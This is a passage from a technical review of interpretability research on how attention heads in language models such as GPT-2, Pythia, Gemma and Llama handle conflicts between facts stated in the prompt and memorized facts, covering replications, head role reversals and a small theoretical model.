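On this account, L10H7 can act as it does on the iPhone prompt without storing any facts about iPhones. Heads such as L9H6 and L9H9 copy "Google", so the model is about to output it. L10H7 then attends to "Google" and lowers its logit. Because L10H7's response depends on what earlier heads have done, copy suppression is also one source of self-repair.

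The account also explains an older puzzle. Studies of narrow tasks had found "negative heads" in GPT-2 small that consistently made the right answer less likely. In one task, John and Mary go to a store, Mary hands someone a bottle of milk, and the model should name John as the recipient. The right answer is in the prompt, so a head that suppresses copies works against it. In Ortu and colleagues' prompts, the copied answer is wrong, and the same head seems to help the model give the factual answer.

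### Repeating the experiments with a true statement

Two teams at the University of Amsterdam, with one author in common, adapted the original code and reran the experiments. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, confirmed for both models that attention contributes more than the MLPs and that a few heads dominate. They also confirmed that these heads attend to the false token, and that those favoring the fact do so by suppressing that token.

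*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect of the edit. GPT-2 small gave factual answers to 50.3% of the prompts with a multiplier of 5 and to 52.7% with a multiplier of 10. When random heads in the same layers were strengthened by up to 10 instead, the model still mostly repeated the false answer, so the effect is specific to these heads. With the two attention weights set to zero, the model gave factual answers to 0.65% of the prompts, the same figure as in the original knockout. Any help the heads normally give the true answer therefore comes from attending to the false one.

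In the original prompts, the copied answer is always false, so they can't show whether the heads suppress false answers or copied ones. Campregher and colleagues separated the two by putting the true answer in the first sentence, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should then reduce correct answers if the heads suppress copied answers, but do little if they suppress false ones.

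Correct answers fell steadily as the multiplier rose. GPT-2 small answered fewer than 90% of the prompts correctly with a multiplier of 5, and fewer than 70% with 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% with 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". Some of the loss at 10 could be general damage to the model, which the random-head comparison can't rule out because it covered only the prompts with false statements. But the decline began at smaller multipliers, and copy suppression predicts such a decline.

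"Memory head" is thus a poor name for L10H7, because the head works against the parametric answer when that answer also appears in the prompt. "Copy suppressor" fits whether or not the prompt contains the parametric answer. The edit improves accuracy when the prompt is false but reduces it when the prompt is true, so anyone using it to make a model more accurate would first need to know whether the prompt is true.

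### Where the true answers came from

If the heads only suppress "Google", "Apple" has to come from somewhere else. Often it could have come from the prompt itself. Campregher and colleagues found that 62.3% of the GPT-2 small prompts contain the true answer inside the subject. Dotsinski and colleagues give examples such as "Microsoft Office 2007", "Honda Aviator" and "Nintendo DS Lite". Once the false company is suppressed, a model can answer correctly by copying a word from the product's name.

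Campregher and colleagues split the prompts by whether the subject contained the true answer and applied a multiplier of 10. GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 71% of the prompts whose subject contained it and on 23% of the others. On 45% of those others, it gave neither candidate. These shares and the sizes of the two groups imply that about 84% of all its factual answers came from prompts with the answer in the subject. Those answers are weak evidence of recall because the model could have copied them from the subject, as with "Microsoft" in "Microsoft Office", though some may still have come from memory.

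The evidence is better for Pythia-6.9B, where only 2,855 of the 10,000 prompts had the answer in the subject. On the remaining 7,145, strengthening the heads raised factual answers from about 30% to about 40%. The model couldn't have copied these answers from the subject, so suppressing the false answer does sometimes lead it to give a memorized one. The gain is much smaller than one would expect from the original figures for GPT-2 small.

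A second problem with the data is that the models did not always give the true answer even without a conflict. Ortu and colleagues describe keeping only prompts that the model completes correctly when the false statement is absent. Dotsinski and colleagues found that this held for 9,137 of Pythia's 10,000 prompts but only 5,179 of GPT-2 small's. After they filtered the data again, they had 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small, and strengthening the two heads still raised factual answers from 5.0% to 46.1%, so the faulty filter didn't create the effect. However, the new filter did not remove prompts whose subject contains the answer.

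The leaked names also affect a finding that had looked like memory retrieval. Ortu and colleagues reported that in early layers the true answer's logit was highest at the position of the subject, such as "iPhone". Dotsinski and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 small overall, but when they sorted the prompts by topic with an automatic classifier, it appeared for "Autos and Vehicles" and not for "Arts and Entertainment", whose prompts tend to be about things like a celebrity's citizenship or a film's original language. They didn't find it at all in Pythia-6.9B, and they argue that the original plots don't show it either.

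The effect of the edit varied by topic in the same way. Two categories, "Autos and Vehicles" and "Computers and Electronics", made up more than half of the original dataset, and nearly all of their prompts ask which company makes a product. Strengthening the two heads put the true answer ahead in these categories and in "Internet and Telecom", but the false answer stayed ahead in all other categories. A test on another dataset, MQuAKE, gave a similar but weaker result, as the model handled only 228 of its prompts well enough to include. Factual answers about computers and electronics rose from 2 of 9 to 8 of 9, while most other categories changed little.

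Dotsinski and colleagues infer that which heads are specialized depends on the domain. Their data partly support this, because the heads with the largest contributions differed slightly in the less common domains. But the leaked answers could produce most of the split even if the heads behaved identically in every domain. L10H7 might lower the false answer by the same amount on every topic, and only the prompts about cars and computers would contain another answer that could be copied in its place. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the leak from the effects of the topic, the task and the difficulty of the questions.

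### Changing the wording

The original prompts favor copying because the second sentence repeats the first word for word up to the answer. Campregher and colleagues tested how much this matters by rewriting the sentences. One version began "Consider iPhone. It was developed by", and another began "Many people know iPhone." They tested all nine pairings of these two forms and the original. In unedited GPT-2 small, the share of factual answers ranged from 0.1% to 21.9%. It was lowest when both sentences used the "Many people know" form and highest when a "Consider" sentence came before one in the original form.

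Strengthening the heads helped in all nine cases, so this part of the original finding is robust. But with a multiplier of 5, the results ranged from 29.0% to 76.5%. A multiplier of 10 worked better than 5 when the two sentences had the same form, but worse when their forms differed. Campregher and colleagues suggest that exact repetition makes copying stronger, so more suppression is needed to overcome it. The best setting for these two heads therefore varies, even in one small model with one set of facts.

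Ortu and colleagues also sorted their prompts by how similar in meaning the true and false answers were. Models of all sizes gave the factual answer more often when the two were close. For the most similar pairs, Pythia-6.9B gave it nearly 45% of the time with no edit.

Both replications also changed the prompt's opening word. Campregher and colleagues tried nine alternatives to "Redefine", including "Repeat" and "Pretend the following is true". The important heads in GPT-2 small still favored the same answers, though their strength varied somewhat. Dotsinski and colleagues tried five others and measured how often the model gave the true answer. They call their edit "ablation", but it strengthens L10H7 and L11H10 by multiplying their attention to the false token by 5. The table gives factual answers as a share of the answers that named either candidate.

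| Prompt for GPT-2 small | No edit | Heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| Assess | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Fact Check | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| Review | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| Validate | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| Verify | 4.3% | 42.7% |
| Redefine, followed by a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

GPT-2 small repeated the falsehood more often after "Fact Check" than after "Redefine", although "Fact Check" might be expected to make a model more careful. Dotsinski and colleagues guess that this happened because "Fact Check" and "Review" often open headlines of articles that support a claim. One word changed the result of the same edit by almost 20 percentage points.

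The last row replaces the repeated sentence with a question, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". With no edit, the model gave the true answer about half the time, roughly as often as it did on the original prompts with the heads strengthened. Some of this may reflect the choice of questions, because the researchers used a partly different set of 4,329 prompts and kept only questions that GPT-2 small answered correctly without the false statement. Still, the low starting point of 4% in the original experiment is evidently due in large part to having the model complete a repeated sentence.

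The 94.0% figure is less impressive than it looks because it excludes more than 1,300 prompts on which the edited model named neither candidate. The model gave the true answer on 2,751 of all 4,329 prompts, or 64%. The edit removed 1,996 false answers but added only 593 true ones. Other words replaced most of the lost false answers, much as "the" ranked above both cities in the invented example about Warsaw and London. This pattern is much easier to explain if the heads only suppress copies than if they supply facts.

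### Heads that change sides

Campregher and colleagues sorted prompts for GPT-2 small by the kind of answer they call for, such as a location, a language or an organization, and scored each important head within each group. The strength of the heads varied a good deal between groups, but each head kept favoring the same side, either the fact or the copy. Strength depended far more on the kind of answer than on the kind of subject.

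In Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, some heads had a large influence on one kind of answer and almost none on another. L20H18, one of the three heads in the original edit, was important for locations and languages but not for organizations. The tokens its OV circuit promotes most are also about places and languages, so it resembles the geographical head that Yu and colleagues found in a smaller Pythia model.

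Two heads, L18H10 and L24H5, favored the true answer in some cases and the false answer in others. L24H5 favored the false answer when the answer was a location, the true answer when it was a language, and neither strongly when it was an organization. Over the whole dataset, the average Δ was 0.00 for L18H10 and 0.03 for L24H5, so ranking heads by this average would make both seem unimportant.

An invented case shows how the average misleads. Suppose that one head adds 0.8 logits to the false answer's lead on half of the prompts and subtracts 0.8 on the other half, while a second head does nothing. Both have an average of zero. The standard deviation, which measures how far individual values typically lie from the average, is 0.8 for the first head and zero for the second. For L24H5 it is 0.78. Since the average is so close to zero, the typical size of the head's contribution is about the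 same:

√(0.03² + 0.78²) ≈ 0.78 logits

The separate averages for locations and languages show that a head can favor context on one topic and memory on another. A large standard deviation alone wouldn't show this, because random variation between prompts could also produce one. A head's label can therefore depend on the dataset. L24H5 would probably rank as a context head on prompts about capitals and as a memory head on prompts about official languages. Yu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both chose their heads using prompts about capitals.

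The ranking methods described earlier would mostly miss such heads on mixed data, so a head that is in neither group may do nothing, or it may do two opposite things.

L24H5's role is less clear. Δ can't distinguish a head that recalls the true language from one that suppresses the false language. The tokens L24H5 promotes most relate almost entirely to English-speaking Commonwealth countries, so it seems to hold some geographical content and is probably not a general copy suppressor like L10H7. But this doesn't explain why it favors the prompt for places and the truth for languages. Campregher and colleagues didn't strengthen or remove it on separate categories, so its effect on the model's actual answers is unknown. They suspect that heads become more specialized as models grow, but two models from different families can't establish this. They say a proper test would compare several sizes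 within one family.

### A newer model

Dotsinski and colleagues also ran the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, which is close to Pythia-6.9B in size but much more recent. The two answers again competed in the later layers, but the researchers couldn't find a few heads that controlled the outcome. Only one head, L27H20, contributed strongly to the false answer. Many heads each contributed a little to the true answer. Switching off L27H20 and strengthening the two best factual heads, L28H15 and L31H14, were both only mildly effective, raising the share of factual answers from 15% to 22%.

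They offer two explanations. The roles may be more dispersed in Llama, so that editing one or two heads can't do much. Or the specialized heads may exist, but the logit lens may have failed to find them. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix as if the last layer had produced it. Other researchers have found it unreliable in some models, and it gave odd results in Llama: practically no signal for either answer appeared in the first 15 layers, and about half of the final logits appeared only in the last layer.

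This projection measures only the direct effect of a single head at the last position. If much of Llama's computation works through later layers, the most important heads could have low scores, and L28H15 and L31H14 may have been the wrong heads to strengthen.

When Kahardipraja and colleagues removed context heads from an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, removing 60 did more to restore the true answer than removing 20. This fits the idea of dispersed roles, but it fits the other explanation equally well, because they found the heads by tracing relevance back through the whole network, which includes indirect effects. The prompts and the measure of success also differed. Deciding between the explanations would require ranking Llama's heads by total effect on the "Redefine" prompts and seeing how many it takes to change the answer.

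## Experiments that vary the conflict, the task and the model

A head that promotes "Warsaw" on one prompt might promote "London" on another. Li and colleagues found two heads in a Gemma model whose effects reversed between substitution conflicts and coherent conflicts, in which a fluent passage supports the false answer. A model's answer can also change while every head keeps its role. Suppose one head always adds 3 logits to London, while another adds 2 to Warsaw after one phrasing of the question and 4 after another. The model's answer changes from London to Warsaw, although each head still promotes the same answer. Only some of the experiments that vary the prompt, the task or the model can distinguish these cases.

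### Removing the same components under each conflict

Li and colleagues asked a 26-layer Gemma model for capitals with no conflict, with a substitution conflict and with a coherent conflict. They zeroed the attention module (all of a layer's heads together), the MLP or the whole layer, one layer at a time, and measured how the probability of the true capital changed. Nearly every removal lowered that probability with no conflict and raised it under the coherent conflict, while the results under the substitution conflict were mixed. Six attention modules and one MLP raised the probability in all three settings when removed, but no whole layer did.

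Much of this pattern could arise even if the heads' roles don't change. When a model is almost certain of Warsaw, almost any damage to it will make Warsaw less likely. Under the coherent conflict, the true capital had an average probability of only 0.03, so damage could hardly lower it and might well raise it by making London less likely. Measuring how much of the pattern comes from this effect would require comparing the removals with random changes of the same size.

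The results for single heads are more informative. The table shows the change in each answer's probability for the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the contextual answer in substitution conflicts. The notation (9, 3) means layer 9, head 3.

| Head removed | Contextual answer, substitution | Contextual answer, coherent | Parametric answer, substitution | Parametric answer, coherent |
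|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| (15, 6) | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| (9, 3) | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| (13, 5) | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

Li and colleagues call these four heads "context heads", which is confusing because they all worked against the contextual answer in substitution conflicts. Two of them, (8, 0) and (15, 6), also did so in coherent conflicts, though less strongly. The other two supported the contextual answer in coherent conflicts. For example, (9, 3) suppressed London, the contextual answer, and promoted Warsaw when the context was a single false sentence, but did the opposite when it was a fluent passage.

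Selection alone probably did not produce these reversals. The researchers picked the heads for their large effects in substitution conflicts, so we would expect smaller effects elsewhere, but not opposite effects of a similar size. General damage is harder to rule out, because anything that weakens the answer "London" in a coherent conflict tends to help the runner-up.

The table also can't show whether the two heads wrote different information under the two conflicts. Removing a head measures its total effect, which includes how the more than a dozen layers after layer 9 use its output. Head (9, 3) might write the same information about Poland on both prompts, and later heads might use it to recall Warsaw in one case and to locate London in the other. Direct logit attribution under both conflicts would help distinguish these possibilities. Whatever its cause, the reversal matters to someone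 who plans to remove the head, because removal would help in one kind of conflict and backfire in the other.

Li and colleagues attribute the reversals to differences in what the heads receive from earlier layers. They call the general phenomenon CP superposition, in which one component contributes to both contextual and parametric answers, depending on the input. They also give a theoretical account of how training could produce such heads. Their control method, JuICE, uses only heads whose effects agree across types of conflict.

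### Keeping the facts and changing the task

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, came closer to separating what a head writes from what later components do with it. Their experiments concern which of several facts in the prompt a head serves, not whether it serves context or memory. Each prompt describes a small network of made-up names by stating whether A links to B, B links to C, and A links to C. Given the same facts, the model has to say in one task whether there is a path from A through B to C, and in another whether A links directly to C.

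The researchers measured two properties of a head. Influence is how much a later component responds when they push the head's output up or down along a fixed direction:

influence of i on j = (response of j to +δ at i − response of j to −δ at i) / 2δ

A head's importance is how much the correct answer's lead over the other answer shrinks when the head's output is replaced with its average. A head can therefore strongly influence another head but have little importance for the answer.

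The experiments covered three heads (H1, H2 and H3, in order of depth) and one later point in the residual stream, in five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Influence changed with the task in all five models. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the question from the path to the direct link raised H1's influence on H3 from 0.0107 to 0.0238 and changed its influence on H2 from −0.0145 to 0.0010.

Mohapatra and Bassett also found that the pattern of influence changed more between tasks than the pattern of importance did, in all four models where they compared the two. But the residual stream point accounts for at least 97.8% of the squared size of the importance pattern, so this comparison is weak evidence about heads. When only the three heads were included, influence changed more than importance in two models and less in the other two.

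Their most direct test left even the question unchanged. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B had to say whether a link was present, the one in Fact 1 on some prompts and the one in Fact 2 on others. The researchers had recorded the average difference in early-layer activations, Fact 2 questions minus Fact 1 questions. Starting at the part of the question that names the fact, they added this difference to the residual stream if the question was about Fact 1 and subtracted it if the question was about Fact 2. On all 512 prompts where the two facts called for different answers, each model then gave the answer for the other fact. Random edits at the same place changed no answers.

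They switched each fact between present and absent and measured how far each head's output moved. A fact's response share is its part of the total squared movement. When the question was about Fact 1, the edit raised Fact 2's share by 78.9 percentage points at H2 and 97.1 at H3 in Gemma, and by 68.7 and 91.8 in Qwen. With the weights and the prompt's wording unchanged, the same heads now responded mostly to a different fact.

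A head can respond to a fact without retrieving it, since earlier heads may already have brought the fact to the last position. Restoring H2 or H3 to its output from before the edit undid at most 1.6% of the edit's effect on the answer. Most heads in the later layers also switched to the new fact, and the median head there scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen, out of a maximum of 1. The change of role was real, but it occurred across much of the network, and neither of the two heads controlled it.

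Mohapatra and Bassett then tested whether the link between two heads had also changed. For each prompt, they built one linear map from changes in H2's output to changes in H3's output before the edit, and another after it. They replaced H2's output with its output from a prompt with one fact altered, and used the maps to predict H3's response. Using the map for the current task instead of an average of the two reduced the mean squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen.

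In a last experiment, the researchers used versions of both models that they had fine-tuned on such networks. They asked the models whether two links were both present, so one link could affect the answer only if the other was present. They added the same change to H2's output whether or not the link could affect the answer. When it could, H3's mean squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen. This shows that a head's effect can change even when its contribution does not. Head (9, 3) in Li and colleagues' experiment might be an example.

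### Moving a role to another prompt

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether the output of a head that performs a particular function carries that function into another prompt. The experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as arithmetic and adding clock times. Quirke looked for heads that were necessary for a task, and checked that a simple classifier could read the task from their outputs and that restoring those outputs repaired the damage from removing them. Many researchers would label a head on this evidence.

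In Qwen2.5-7B, the leading head for clock times passed all three tests, and restoring its output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied the head's output from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.21, but copying the output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the head had carried general information about the prompt rather than the operation. About 8 of the 15 model-task combinations received the full test, and none showed a clean transfer.

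Quirke's result seems to contradict the experiments in which Kahardipraja and colleagues copied head outputs into other people's biographies and got answers to questions that weren't there. The prompts may explain the difference, since the biographies contained no question for the inserted outputs to override, while Quirke's target prompts already specified a different operation. When Quirke checked his method, known function vectors did work in prompts that left the task open. Knowledge conflicts are more like his target prompts because two answers compete, so a head output that can supply a missing instruction might not determine which answer the model gives.

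### When a new search finds different heads

Repeating a search on new prompts often produces a different list of heads, but the heads may not have changed roles. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for the connections between components that the models need to copy a sequence of tokens. They ran the search separately on common and rare tokens and repeated each search three times. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three repeats on the same kind of token. Yet circuits from different repeats worked almost equally well on each other's test data. Connections that seemed specific to one token frequency also helped nearly as much with the others, so the searches had found different parts of one redundant mechanism.

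Copying in Llama 3.1 8B seems to be similar. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, used prompts in which a true but irrelevant sentence distracts the model, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". For each of 19 relations, they searched for the 80 heads (of 1,024) whose removal best restored the right answer's lead over the distractor. They then measured recovery:

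recovery = (lead gained by removing the heads) / (lead lost to the distractor)

A value of 1 means that removal exactly undid the distraction, and a higher value means that it overshot.

The lists differed between relations, and each worked best on the relation that had produced it, but some heads appeared repeatedly. Removing the 80 most common heads gave an average recovery of 1.35, close to the 1.40 from each relation's own list, while removing 80 rarely found heads gave 0.08. So the heads that encourage copying largely keep that role across relations, though their strength varies somewhat. Many heads are involved, since removing only the 20 most common gave a recovery of 0.36. This fits the weak effects of editing one or two heads in the same model on the "Redefine" prompts. Recovery is a difference between two logits, so it can't show whether removing heads raised the logit for "Beijing"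 or only lowered the one for "Tokyo".

Heads found on one kind of prompt sometimes fail on another. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C and measured how the number of Bs shifted its preference between two answer words. Removing one head eliminated 91% of the shift when all the Bs came first, but removing 12 heads eliminated only 66% when all the Cs came first. They also selected eight heads for each order and tested whether those heads could reproduce the shift in the other orders. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than doing nothing, the results ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. Different heads evidently matter for the same count when the order changes, but this doesn't establish that any head switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other.

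The best support for a stable context label comes from tasks that use only one source. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes heads that help a model retrieve information from a text. Removing them severely damaged retrieval but hardly affected arithmetic or questions such as which country Paris belongs to. Kahardipraja and colleagues' context heads had failed a similar test, partly because some of them read the question. Heads chosen more narrowly for retrieving answers therefore seem unnecessary for recall, at least when the prompt offers no competing answer.

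### Labels across samples and prompt orders

Other researchers label heads by where they attend. Makou and colleagues sorted the 1,088 heads in their five Pythia models into four groups: heads that attend mostly to the start of the text, heads that spread their attention widely, heads that attend to the previous token, and induction heads, which help continue repeated sequences. Between 77% and 87% of heads kept their label when the sample of prompts changed. Halving or doubling the thresholds that define the groups changed 7% to 35% of the labels.

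These figures overstate how stable the more interesting heads are. In every model, most heads were in the first two groups, so many labels would agree by chance. With the reported group sizes, two random assignments would agree on 31% of heads in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (2026) gives separate figures for attention sinks and other heads in GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models, using 20 prompts. Attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to one uninformative token, usually the first, had their most common label on 96% to 99% of prompts, compared with 64% to 74% for other heads. A head that reads "London" or "Poland" would be in the less stable group, at least on those prompts.

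The order of the prompt matters too. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave models short logic problems, such as "A is True, B is False, (A and B) is". They ranked heads by how much removing them hurt the answer, kept the top-ranked ones and grouped those by what they attended to. Splitting heads attend to the commas between clauses, transmission heads gather information within a clause, and fact-retrieval heads attend to the words "True" and "False". The table shows how many heads had each role when the facts came first and, after the arrow, when the logical expression came first.

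| Model | Splitting | Transmission | Fact-retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66 → 116 | 129 → 114 | 175 → 167 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87 → 170 | 169 → 142 | 217 → 200 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 119 → 139 | 106 → 146 | 98 → 92 |
| Mistral 7B | 118 → 123 | 99 → 109 | 97 → 75 |

The number of splitting heads nearly doubled in Qwen3-14B but barely changed in Mistral. Fact-retrieval heads, the closest of the three to context heads, declined by 5% to 8% in the Qwen and Llama models and by 23% in Mistral. Some of these changes come from heads that entered or left the group of important heads, and the totals don't show whether heads exchanged roles. Each head was labeled only with its highest-scoring role, so a small shift in attention could change the label of a head that has two roles.

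When Chen and colleagues removed heads by role, the labels predicted the damage in Qwen but not in Llama or Mistral. In Qwen3-14B, removing 32 fact-retrieval heads reduced the right answer's lead in probability by 0.58, whereas removing 32 heads from outside the labeled groups increased it by 0.05. In Llama, accuracy fell from 60% to about 55% regardless of which role or how many heads they removed. Guessing would get about half of these true-or-false problems right, so Llama had little accuracy to lose. In Mistral, removing unlabeled heads also did severe damage. Heads with similar attention patterns can therefore differ in importance between models.

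### Other architectures

State-space models such as Mamba have no attention heads. They compress the text so far into a state that they update at each token. Hybrid models combine this with attention. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, compared both designs with ordinary transformers, using models of about 1 billion parameters and treating parts of the state-space layers as heads. They took each head's average output on a task, inserted it into a prompt with scrambled examples, and checked whether the right answer became more likely. Their parametric tasks asked for facts such as a country's capital, and their contextual tasks included judging the sentiment of a passage.

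The most important heads for the two kinds of task overlapped little in both transformers, both hybrids and Mamba2, the successor to Mamba. They overlapped more in Mamba, but the researchers had to count each of its layers as a single head. This left so few heads that the top 2% contained none, and a layer that does two jobs in separate parts would appear as one shared head.

The low overlap is only weak evidence that models have separate context and memory heads, because recalling a capital and judging sentiment differ in much more than the source of the answer. The method also finds heads that convey which task to perform, and these don't necessarily supply the answer. Removing the top heads reduced performance less on the contextual tasks, so the method may have missed much of what those tasks rely on. None of the prompts contained context that contradicted the model's memory, so the experiment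 can't show whether a head switches from supporting one source to supporting the other when they conflict.

Makou and colleagues found the cleanest separation of copying from memory in small transformers that they trained for the purpose, ten models with four layers each. A token at the start of the prompt signaled whether to copy an answer from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and use a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, removing the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not memory, and removing the MLPs in those layers did the reverse.

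The separation in these models was between heads and MLPs, not between two kinds of heads. Their task was also easier than the one a language model faces in a conflict, because the first token always indicated which source to use. But they show that a transformer can keep the two sources separate, and that these methods can detect the separation where it exists.

### Phrasing and post-training

Model behavior varies far more than one would predict from any of these head experiments. When Fouilhé and colleagues rephrased the question, Qwen3-14B's share of memorized answers rose by 95 points, the largest change among their 31 models, although their abstract gives the maximum as 80. Qwen3-32B's share rose from 2.1% to 95.2%, while the older GPT-2 models varied by only 7 to 16 points across five phrasings.

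Fouilhé and colleagues did not alter any heads, so their results don't show whether heads changed roles. The weights are the same under every phrasing. The whole swing could come from a stable copying head and a stable recall head whose relative strength changed, or from heads that reverse, like (9, 3).

Their other tests bear on why (9, 3) reversed. Coherent passages increased the share of contextual answers in all 31 models, by 1 to 57 points. But in Pythia-2.8B, placing 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question also raised that share, from 29% to 93%. In other model families the same text often lowered the share, by 39 points in one Ministral model. A coherent passage is both longer and more persuasive than a single false sentence, so it is unclear which difference made Li and colleagues' heads reverse. Repeating their removals with unrelated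 text of the same length would help settle this.

Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, made some models give more memorized answers and others fewer. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it reduced memorized answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 in the Reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but raised them by 20.9 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. The effect also varied with model size within a family. On questions about who wrote a book, post-training lowered the memorized share by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 7.2 in Qwen3-14B. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text without the chat format that assistants normally receive, so the results may not match how these models behave in use.

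Unlike rephrasing a prompt, post-training changes the weights, so it may change a head's QK and OV circuits. Anyone who labels heads in a base model would need to retest them in the assistant made from it.

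## Theory of how one head can serve both sources

Head (9, 3) in Gemma favored one answer after a single false sentence and the other after a fluent passage, although its weights did not change. To explain how this can happen, Li and colleagues designed a transformer small enough to analyze by hand, with two layers, one attention head per layer, and no MLPs. The second head both copies from the prompt and recalls facts, and four constants in its weights determine which answer it favors.

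### Two tasks with the same last word

The model must do two tasks. In factual recall, the prompt has one subject among filler words and ends with a fixed query word, and the model gives the answer paired with that subject. Each subject is a single token that stands for a question, such as "the capital of Poland". In induction, the prompt has no subject. The query word appears in the middle and again at the end, and the model repeats the filler word that followed it the first time.

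In the Poland prompt, "is" acts as the query word because it comes before "London" and again before the missing answer. A conflict prompt combines the two tasks by including "is London" and "Poland" separately and ending with "is". Training includes no such prompts, so it doesn't specify which answer is right.

The construction can copy only filler words, so "London" has to be a filler word. In a real model, "London" is also the answer to a question about the United Kingdom.

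### What the two heads contain

The first head attends from each position to the previous one and adds a tag that records the word there. After this layer, the vector for "London" contains London's embedding and a tag meaning "the previous word was 'is'".

The second head's weights are easiest to read with some notation. Let e(x) be the embedding of word x, u(x) its unembedding vector, t(x) the tag for "the previous word was x", q the query word, and G(s) the answer paired with subject s. The key-query matrix (the head's QK circuit) and the output-value matrix (its OV circuit) are

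W_KQ = C₁ · t(q) e(q)ᵀ + C₂ · Σₛ e(s) e(q)ᵀ

W_OV = C₃ · Σₖ u(k) e(k)ᵀ + C₄ · Σₛ u(G(s)) e(s)ᵀ

where s runs over the subjects and k over the filler words. Each matrix is the sum of an induction term and a recall term:

- C₁ makes the final "is" attend to the word that followed the earlier "is", which is "London".
- C₂ makes it attend to any subject, here "Poland".
- C₃ copies whatever filler word the head reads.
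- C₄ converts a subject into its answer, "Poland" into "Warsaw".

Each product in these sums works like an entry in a lookup table. For example, u(k) e(k)ᵀ turns e(k) into u(k) and turns any vector at right angles to e(k) into zero. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) describes weight matrices as associative memories for this reason, and Li and colleagues adapted its setup. One matrix can hold many entries because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other. In the 128 dimensions that Bietti and colleagues used, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 0.09 in absolute value.

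Li and colleagues prove that constants exist with which this model does both tasks with perfect accuracy. The proof uses ordinary softmax attention and requires random embeddings with many dimensions and a first head that attends almost entirely to the previous word.

### When the head copies and when it recalls

On a conflict prompt of T tokens, the second head's attention score is C₁ for "London", C₂ for "Poland" and about zero for the other T − 2 positions. The softmax denominator is

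D = exp(C₁) + exp(C₂) + (T − 2)

"London" therefore gets a share exp(C₁)/D of the attention, and "Poland" gets exp(C₂)/D. Multiplying each share by the strength of the matching output term gives the logits:

London: exp(C₁) · C₃ / D

Warsaw: exp(C₂) · C₄ / D

Both logits have the same denominator, so the model gives the fact if exp(C₁)·C₃ < exp(C₂)·C₄ and otherwise gives the copied word. The table shows the results for C₁ = 2, C₃ = 1 and C₄ = 1.4, with logits calculated for a ten-token prompt.

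| | C₂ = 1.5 | C₂ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| exp(C₁) · C₃ | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| exp(C₂) · C₄ | 6.27 | 8.47 |
| London's logit | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Warsaw's logit | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Answer | London | Warsaw |

In both columns, the head's weights contain both terms and the head raises both logits. Ranking heads by logit difference would still label it a context head in the first column and a memory head in the second. The label changes at C₂ ≈ 1.66, although nothing about the head changes abruptly there. Testing each task alone wouldn't reveal the difference either, because with these constants the model does both tasks correctly on either side of the threshold.

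If C₂ had the same value for all subjects, a given model would always copy or always recall on prompts like these. A single head can change roles between prompts if the constants differ between subjects, as Li and colleagues say they should in practice. The two columns could then describe an obscure country and a famous one in the same model. Li and colleagues connect this to Yu and colleagues' finding that models rely more on memory for countries that are common in the training data.

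That connection is plausible, but they haven't derived it, because their analysis of training assumes that each fact appears exactly once. The effect of frequency is also missing in some newer models, including Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more data may store even rare facts so well that frequency stops mattering, or that the word-frequency estimates they used don't match Qwen3's training data. The first explanation is compatible with the theory, since C₂ and C₄ could be about the same for every country.

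The prompt can also change whether a head copies or recalls. If "is London" appears twice, both copies of "London" attract attention, and the copying side of the rule doubles from 7.39 to 14.78. The head in the second column would then copy instead of recalling. Li and colleagues don't analyze repetition, but this effect follows from their formula and suggests one way a longer passage could reverse a head's role. It can't be the whole explanation for Gemma, because the coherent passages mostly repeat the false city after words other than "is".

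### Removing the first head

The first head never writes either answer, so its direct effect on both logits is essentially zero. Yet the copying depends on it. Without the tag, the second head can't distinguish "London" from any other filler word, and London's attention score drops from C₁ to zero. Since exp(0) = 1, the logits become

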